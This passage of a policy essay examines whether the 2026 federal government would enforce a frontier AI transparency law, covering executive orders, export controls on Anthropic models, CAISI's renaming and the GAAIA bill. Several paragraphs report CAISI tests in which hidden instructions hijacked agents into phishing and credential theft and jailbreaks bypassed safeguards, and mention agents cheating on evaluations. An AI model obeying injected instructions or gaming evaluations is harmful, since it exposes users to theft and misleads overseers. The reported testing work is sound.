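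The other case concerned Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make sexual images of real people. Both chambers had passed it almost unanimously. xAI sued on 29 July 2026, three days before the ban took effect, and in August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a lawsuit without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing cited the December order. Government lawyers complained that the ban could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned that excessive state measures could harm national security. Minnesota's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the suit, pointing out that xAI's own Grok had made sexual images of people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced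 about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

In his order, Trump had told his advisers to draft a preemption bill that left child safety laws alone, but he did not bar the department from challenging those laws in court.

Neither case involved a frontier transparency law, so they reveal little about the department's view of safety plans and incident reports. But they show that the department can find lawyers and meet court deadlines when the White House cares about the result. A staff shortage would therefore be a poor excuse for neglecting a federal frontier law.

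Trump's advisers delivered their recommended legislative framework for Congress in March 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later directive summarises it as covering children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and workforce training. The list does not include safety plans, audits or incident reports for frontier models. So when the administration described the national standard it wanted, it left out most of what Obernolte and Trahan would offer in exchange for preemption three months later.

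### What changed after Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which has unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. By early May, the Commerce Department had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access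 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they jointly choose which partners get early access. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Every step the order sets out for developers is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone build a biological weapon or for deceiving its developers.

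Commentators drew opposite conclusions about the order. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required permits anyway without a statute to rely on, and the order cites none. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order was a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's had been. Trump's order told agencies to build a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

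Ten days after Trump signed it, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover giving foreigners access to it inside the United States. A security vulnerability prompted the department's decision, and people still disagree about how serious it was. A company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's citizenship, so Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from the public entirely, as Bullock explains. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

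Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

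The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, within days of their 60-day deadline. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials still would not provide them.

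### A will to enforce, or only to use discretion?

These events weaken the simplest version of the doubt, that Trump's officials would never act against an AI company over safety. Salib's description of an administration "explicitly and stridently opposed" to AI safety regulation was fair in June 2025. A year later, officials had made a leading developer withdraw its best product, at a cost far above $3 million, the highest fine under any state frontier law. Agencies also wrote a complicated framework on a short deadline that summer. This suggests that the new Under Secretary of Commerce proposed in the FRONTIER Act could write the three sets of rules it requires within 180 days, if the White House wants it done.

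Enforcing a statute, though, means applying a public rule to every company it covers, even when officials like the company or the violation frightens nobody. In 2026, administration officials instead acted on particular models for reasons they mostly kept private. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" because officials shaped the industry case by case without setting out any rules.

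The table compares the main federal steps on frontier models in 2026.

| Step | Did the law oblige the company to comply? | Could the public read the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review under the June order | No | No; the benchmark is classified and the framework secret |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | No; there was no general rule on which models they would cover |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No, though refusing looked risky | No |
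| White House Accord, September | No | Yes |

A frontier transparency law would be both compulsory and public. Nothing in the table is both.

The Accord in the last row is the closest the administration has come to the content of the House bills. On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies committed to independent audits and strong internal controls, among other things, and Duball described the commitments as "morally binding" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

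Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

I take the Accord to be stronger evidence about enforcement than the Fable episode.

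By September, officials had seen what Mythos could do and had brought the companies' leaders together. The FRONTIER Act was already before the House, and officials could have asked Congress to make audits compulsory. They accepted a promise from the companies instead. A more charitable reading is that companies that have accepted audits in principle will find it harder to fight a bill that requires them.

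Later announcements are consistent with this. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November, the Justice Department set up a second AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This is enforcement, but against misuse, which mostly concerns what people do with AI, whereas a frontier law governs what developers must publish and report.

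The earlier arithmetic, where the federal law was worth 10 points on paper, can be adjusted for the difference between emergencies and routine work. Suppose that 4 of those points come from emergency powers over dangerous models, which officials have a 0.8 chance of using. The other 6 come from routine work, such as reading safety plans, licensing auditors and fining companies that report late, which officials have a 0.3 chance of doing. The law then delivers 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5 points, as if p were 0.5. With a 0.3 chance that Congress later strengthens the law, the trade is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.77 when states always enforce their own laws, or 0.46 when they do so six times in ten. A p of 0.5 meets only the second threshold, so the trade makes sense only for someone who expects states to enforce their laws unreliably.

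Even that may overstate the value of the trade. Officials withdrew Fable without any new statute, and if they can do the same again, the public gets much of the emergency protection whether or not the bill passes. The federal law would then add mainly its 1.8 points of routine work, compared with the 4 points that the existing state laws were worth in the example.

Defenders of the bills can reasonably reply that the powers officials used in June were poorly suited to the job and that a court might reject them next time. Bullock calls them potentially legally questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process. He argues that without legislation, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will keep handling frontier risks haphazardly, case by case, and increasingly as matters of national security. The Center for American Progress, which trusts Trump far less, also wants Congress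 to act. It would let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Distrust of this administration can therefore be a reason to want a federal law. It gives much less support to preemption, because Congress could limit the executive's discretion while leaving state laws in place.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Officials can also enforce a law against some companies and spare others. The long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main reason to worry about this.

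In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress.

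The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

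When the Commerce Department acted against Fable in June, another department was already fighting the company involved. Some observers saw the export controls as a continuation of that fight. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after the fact.

The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's delay that the government was making policy for the whole industry rather than singling Anthropic out. The delays were also similar in length. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad launch. There is also an innocent explanation for why Anthropic came first, since it had built the model with the alarming abilities. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that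 the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The treatment still differed in form. Anthropic received an order after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch and could consider Anthropic's example when deciding how to respond. In the same months, the Justice Department supported xAI against two states. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the department had its own reasons to oppose both state laws. But because the testing framework is secret, nobody outside the government and a few companies can check whether officials hold every developer to the same standard.

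Uneven enforcement would especially harm a frontier transparency law, which depends on companies reporting their own failures. A developer on bad terms with the White House might fear that officials would use an honest incident report as a pretext for suspending its model, which the FRONTIER Act would empower the Secretary of Commerce to do. A developer on good terms might expect officials to overlook a missing report. In both cases the government would learn less about dangerous models. A higher average p would not fix this, because officials could still fail to enforce the law against the company that has the problem.

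### The Commerce Secretary

The Commerce Department would take on most of the proposed federal duties, so its secretary, Howard Lutnick, matters more to enforcement than most members of the Cabinet. He made his clearest public statement on the subject in June 2025, when he announced CAISI's new name. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He added that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

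Lutnick was rejecting safety regulation there while accepting a duty to protect national security. His department then acted in line with that position, negotiating voluntary tests and stepping in forcefully when a model looked like a security threat. His position also suggests he would be most likely to neglect parts of a frontier law such as minimum standards for safety plans or rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, which Bullock thought would make GAAIA better than the state laws. Bullock observes that several of Lutnick's Cabinet colleagues began to take AI risks more seriously after Mythos, but that Lutnick's own views had not visibly changed by July 2026.

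His department also has a stake in whether states give up their authority over AI. The December 2025 order made Lutnick responsible for listing the state AI laws that the administration considered onerous, and for withholding broadband money from the states that had passed them. The list was due by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The White House's June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the testing framework for frontier AI, and gave Commerce a consulting role through its standards institute. The House bills would instead build the federal system inside Commerce. Sponsors have a sound reason for this, since a civilian department can publish its rules and answer questions about them more easily than an intelligence agency can. But the bills would put routine enforcement under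 a secretary who has shown little interest in it, rather than under the officials who led the government's work on frontier AI in 2026.

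## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

Under GAAIA, much of the routine work of a frontier law would have gone to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Its staff would have received incident reports, issued licences to auditors and read their findings. The centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. The renaming changed the centre's stated purpose far more than its daily work, and it removed no enforcement powers, because the centre had never had any. People who doubt that federal officials would enforce a safety law can still reasonably point to the decision.

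### From the founding to a second renaming

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Officials said at the time that the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks.

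In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before release. More than 280 organisations joined a research consortium around it, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The institute, which Commerce had already set up within an existing agency, stayed open. But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and Reuters reported that the administration had kept the institute's technical staff off its delegation to the Paris summit where Vance spoke.

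Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and said it would stay within NIST.

According to a White House fact sheet, Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". CAISI's name then changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

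### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The table compares what officials said the institute was for in 2023 and 2024 with the mission Lutnick's department published in 2025.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Testing of new models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
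| Risks covered | National security threats and wider public harms | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Dropped from the list |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate duty | Added: test adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert influence, and track their adoption |
| Work abroad | Develop shared testing methods with other countries' safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

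The biggest loss was that the new mission left out more everyday harms, such as child sexual abuse material. The old institute's draft guidelines on managing the misuse of AI models, published early in 2025, had covered these harms as well as biological weapons, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*.

It also did not mention models that deceive their developers or escape their control. The state frontier laws require companies to report some incidents of that kind, so an agency running a federal version would need people who understand such behavior. The words "such as" still allowed CAISI to study the problem, and its staff did some related work, including a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

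The emphasis had moved further by March 2026, when NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI in a presentation. Three concerned competition with China and the spread of American AI at home and abroad. The other two were secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

### Did the testing continue?

In November 2024, the institute published its first major evaluation, a joint test with its British counterpart of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers looked at the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and at how well its safeguards held up. They found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, defeated the built-in ones in most cases.

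CAISI published its most prominent evaluation after the renaming on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than DeepSeek's best.

The security results were more striking. In one test, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing an ordinary job. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

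The jailbreak test continues the work on Claude fairly directly. The evaluators also measured how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which reflects the duty on foreign influence that Lutnick had added.

CAISI had a strong political incentive to publish bad news about a Chinese rival, so the DeepSeek report is weak evidence that it would publish bad news about an American company. A better example is OpenAI's September 2025 report that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI's staff were therefore still finding serious problems in American products, though in this case the developer was willing to fix and disclose them.

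NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which show what a model can do if someone defeats its protections. Specialists from other agencies could take part through a task force that the old institute had set up in November 2024. Officials had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions.

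A month later, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out the June executive order, which had put other agencies in charge of testing frontier models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible. He said CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026, help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

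The pause was not total, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, a week after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted all Chinese models or only this one. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with the centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a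 harmful use. The researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, as they had expected them to.

The partnership with Scale began in February 2025 and continued under all three of the institute's names. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. The partnership is good evidence that technical work continued, but because a company published the result, it doesn't show whether CAISI could again publish its own tests of American models.

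### Money, staff and directors

The centre has always been small. The Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives the same figure for 2024, 2025 and 2026, which would mean its funding was not cut when it was renamed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. With either figure, it is hard to dispute IFP's complaint that the centre has too little money for its assigned tasks.

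In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Obernolte thought the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

Staffing is harder to measure. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI was recruiting AI experts in March 2026 as its work under the AI Action Plan grew. By November, the Associated Press was calling CAISI "tiny" and reporting staff departures.

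CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director before officials reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, also became acting head of CAISI, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He still held both jobs in early November.

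The November report also cited two former officials, who told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would let political staff soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

### No enforcement powers to lose

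Companies have let both the AI Safety Institute and CAISI test their models, but no developer has ever been required to submit one. Neither body has had the power to demand documents, fine anyone or delay a release. Lutnick's 2025 mission statement for CAISI refers to "voluntary agreements" and "voluntary standards".

Biden's executive order, not the institute, created the only compulsory duty of his term, which was to report safety tests to the Commerce Department. That duty ended with the order, more than four months before Lutnick renamed the institute. Any weakening of enforcement therefore came from the end of the order rather than the renaming.

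The renaming could still have weakened the voluntary system. Companies cooperate with government testers partly because they expect officials to care about the results, and Lutnick's attack on safety standards might have made them doubt that. Even so, more developers signed up. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements by the end of 2024, and three more companies announced theirs in May 2026, after the Mythos model alarmed officials.

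### What a binding law would require

A body that tests models by invitation would need major changes and a firmer legal footing to administer a binding law. Biden's Commerce Department created the institute, and Trump's renamed it and rewrote its mission, both without a vote in Congress. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to put the institute into law, but Congress never passed it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill from Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

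GAAIA would have written CAISI into law too, but only for three years. Its text, by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, sets a tight timetable. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, the latest permitted dates would have been:

- 2 March 2027: the Secretary of Commerce establishes the new centre.
- 2 June 2027: the Secretary appoints its director.
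- 30 June 2027: the director opens a confidential channel for incident reports.
- 1 January 2028: the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors.
- 1 January 2030: the centre's legal authority, the transparency duties and the power to write rules under them all expire.

A director appointed on the last permitted day would have had four weeks to set up the reporting channel, then six months to finish writing the licensing rules, take applications and approve auditors. Federal agencies often need a year or more for a single complicated rule. The largest developers' duties would have been in full effect for two years at most, and the administration would have had to fill the director's job much more reliably than it did in 2026.

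Deciding where in government to put the centre is also difficult. Companies give NIST's testers unreleased models with the safeguards removed partly because NIST can't punish them for what the tests reveal. They might share less with a regulator. Bullock explains that GAAIA would have moved CAISI out of NIST. The drafters tried to protect companies' cooperation by barring governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave the centre under the centre's list of duties.

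That protection might have been too broad. Running the audit programme was on the same list of duties, so a developer could have argued that officials may not act on what it told CAISI during an audit. The sponsors plainly didn't intend this, since the draft also required the director to refer violations to the Attorney General. But the wording left room for the argument, so a final bill would need to separate voluntary testing from compulsory audits more clearly.

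The work would also be different. CAISI's scientists know how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous chemical. Before licensing an auditor, GAAIA's director would have had to find that the auditor's plan could ensure "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defined as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Evaluations can inform that decision but are not enough to settle it. The director would also have needed lawyers to write the rules, economists to weigh benefits, and investigators to check whether auditors were independent of the companies paying them.

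GAAIA would also have had CAISI promote the adoption of AI while overseeing the companies that build it, two jobs that can conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of jobs for nuclear power until Congress decided in 1974 to split it and give safety regulation to a separate agency.

Finding enough technical staff would also be difficult. GAAIA would have let the Secretary hire scientists and engineers outside normal civil service rules and pay them up to a limit tied to the vice president's salary. It would also have removed the 15-person limit on experts NIST could appoint under an existing special hiring power. These changes would have helped, though the best-paid researchers at AI companies earn far more than the vice president. The Tech Force, a separate federal programme, set out to hire 1,000 technologists but had hired only ten by May 2026, according to Nextgov.

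### What $100 million would buy

GAAIA authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, which is ten times the Associated Press's figure for the centre's current funding and nearly seven times IFP's. That would have put CAISI's budget a little above that of its British counterpart, which is about $80 million by the Associated Press's comparison. But the money had to cover 27 duties that the draft listed for the centre's director. The whole audit programme was one of these duties, alongside others such as detecting AI-generated content, combating fraud and identifying occupations where workers need AI training.

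GAAIA partly addressed the fear that Congress would never provide the money. It allowed the director to charge fees to licensed auditors and the largest developers, up to the cost of running the system. CAISI could have spent those fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, so in principle the industry could have paid for its own oversight.

But the director did not have to charge fees, and could set them only by issuing a rule after taking public comment on a draft. CAISI would therefore have needed staff, money and a willing director before it could collect any fees. Fees would have helped an administration that wanted to enforce the law but was short of money, though they would not have made an unwilling administration enforce it.

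Bullock gives a strong reason to spend the money anyway. He thinks that advanced AI could soon require serious regulation, that only the federal government could carry out much of it, and that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. On that view, even a poorly enforced law would be useful if it left behind a larger and more capable CAISI. But Congress could fund CAISI without preempting any state law, and Obernolte's separate CAISI bill offered a way to start.

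### Redirection or survival?

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School a month after the renaming, saw it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. On this reading, the institute's history is a warning, because a new administration changed a safety body's purpose and Congress had no say. Later events strengthen the case: the administration removed a director within days, reportedly paused the centre's publications and brought its officials closer to the White House. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the weakening of federal agencies and the influence of outside interests as reasons to doubt the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

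Others thought the institute had survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response for Americans for Responsible Innovation (which later fought GAAIA), described the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties and from industry. The record since then offers considerable support for this view. An administration that disliked the idea of AI safety could have closed the institute in January 2025, when it revoked the order behind it. Instead, it continued the institute's testing and signed agreements with more companies.

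Both readings fit the facts. The testing survived, probably because it served national security, which Lutnick cared about, but the administration took much more control over its purpose and over who could see the results. A frontier transparency law needs the testing, but it also needs officials who will publish unwelcome findings and act on them, and CAISI looks weakest there.

A statute could have limited that control. GAAIA would have required the director to publish periodic summaries of audit findings and to report to Congress every year on safety incidents. An administration could not lawfully have paused those reports with a phone call, but it could still have withheld much of their content. The draft let the director redact the audit summaries to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety, and it barred the incident reports from disclosing information that would compromise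 any of the three.

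## Would Congress strengthen a weak first law?

Even people who wanted a federal frontier transparency law expected it to need strengthening, and GAAIA's auditing rules show why. An auditor could have found a developer's safeguards inadequate, but Bullock pointed out that the draft did not clearly oblige the developer to improve them. CAISI could have penalised a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Officials could have tried to fix this by regulation, but Bullock warned that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so a clearer statute would have been safer.

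A bill's sponsors can fix such a gap by editing the draft before it passes, but afterwards they need another act of Congress. The worked example above mostly used a 0.3 chance of later strengthening (q), and the trade looked much worse at 0.1.

### What a second law would have to get through

AI bills usually fall under more than one committee. GAAIA's 45 sections covered auditing, schools, labour statistics and much else. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, while Energy and Commerce handles most technology and consumer law, and either can hold up a bill they share. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted one dedicated Senate panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland later promised a joint House-Senate committee while campaigning to replace Chuck Schumer as the Senate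 Democrats' leader (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Such panels can hold hearings and build expertise, but they usually can't send a bill to the floor, so the existing committees would keep their power to delay.

A majority leader's support may not be enough to get an AI law through Congress. Schumer took up AI in 2023 as majority leader and ran much of the Senate's work on it through private meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the secrecy a consequential mistake. The effort led to the 2024 roadmap that Ball and Rozenshtein cited, but not to an AI safety statute.

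On the Senate floor, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to close debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a preemption bill needed seven Democrats, as Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism*. Budget reconciliation bills can pass with a simple majority, but only if their provisions are mainly about taxes and spending, so the moratorium's drafters tied it to broadband money. An amendment requiring developers to act on their auditors' findings would be hard to tie to federal spending in the same way.

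The president can also veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

A bill to strengthen the law can be likely to clear each obstacle and still probably fail overall. Suppose it had a 0.7 chance of getting through each of four stages: the committees, the House floor, the Senate filibuster and the president's desk. If the stages were independent, its overall chance would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. On the figures in the earlier example, and assuming that states always enforce their own laws, federal enforcement would then need a 0.81 chance to make the trade worthwhile. The stages aren't independent, though, since a frightening incident could improve the odds at all four.

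Lobbyists need to win at only one of these stages. In his case for a deal, Leicht described how Leading the Future might do it. This super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Leicht thought it could call congressional offices, mention the money, and name safety groups it would rather they didn't meet. If a popular bill on jobs or children also had frontier safety clauses, lobbyists could have those obscure clauses removed and leave the popular parts alone.

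Companies would also have less reason to compromise. Those that want to be rid of state AI laws have a motive to accept federal duties in return for preemption, because challenging state laws in court is slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, observed that lawsuits can tackle only one state law at a time and that challengers must prove each one unconstitutional. Bullock argued in 2025 that banning state regulation first would reduce Congress's incentive to trade policy for preemption later. He was criticising the moratorium, which offered no federal duties, but his point also applies to trading preemption for a modest first law. After that law passed, a company would gain nothing by agreeing to a second until the preemption clause neared its sunset and the company wanted it renewed.

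The history of the House bill fits this account. Between June and November 2026, its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and gave the government power to suspend dangerous models. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that they then proposed letting the government order specific corrective actions. That power would answer Bullock's complaint about audits. The sponsors made all these changes while they still needed votes.

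### How preemption failed twice

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget package. By late June it was in trouble in the Senate, and Republican governors and state legislators were lobbying against it. On Sunday 29 June its main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses.

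The deal lasted about a day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis that night showing the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. On Monday night she joined an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and backed it too, and the amendment passed 99 to 1.

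That margin exaggerates the opposition, since the moratorium's own sponsor voted against it. It is also weak evidence of support for frontier safety laws. Blackburn had been ready to accept preemption when she thought children and musicians would keep their protection. Transformer thought a moratorium aimed only at laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. If so, the three state frontier laws are more vulnerable to preemption than the vote suggests, because the FRONTIER Act's narrower clause targets them.

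Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Trump urged them on, writing that the country must have "one Federal Standard". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea a poison pill. Negotiators left it out of the final text in December, and within days Trump signed his order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

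### How many AI bills became law?

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, shows how few AI bills advance. Its section on civil liberties and consumer protection had 27 entries on 3 August 2026. One had become law, the only enacted law on the whole list, one had passed the Senate, and the other 25 had gone no further than introduction or committee. The list can miss AI provisions that Congress passes inside larger bills, as Congress often does with the defence bill. Most bills on any subject die in committee, often because their sponsors only wanted to make a point.

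State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, Quinlan reported, and they have enacted hundreds over the past several years. Most of their bills fail, as most do in Congress, but a subject gets many more chances in fifty legislatures than in one.

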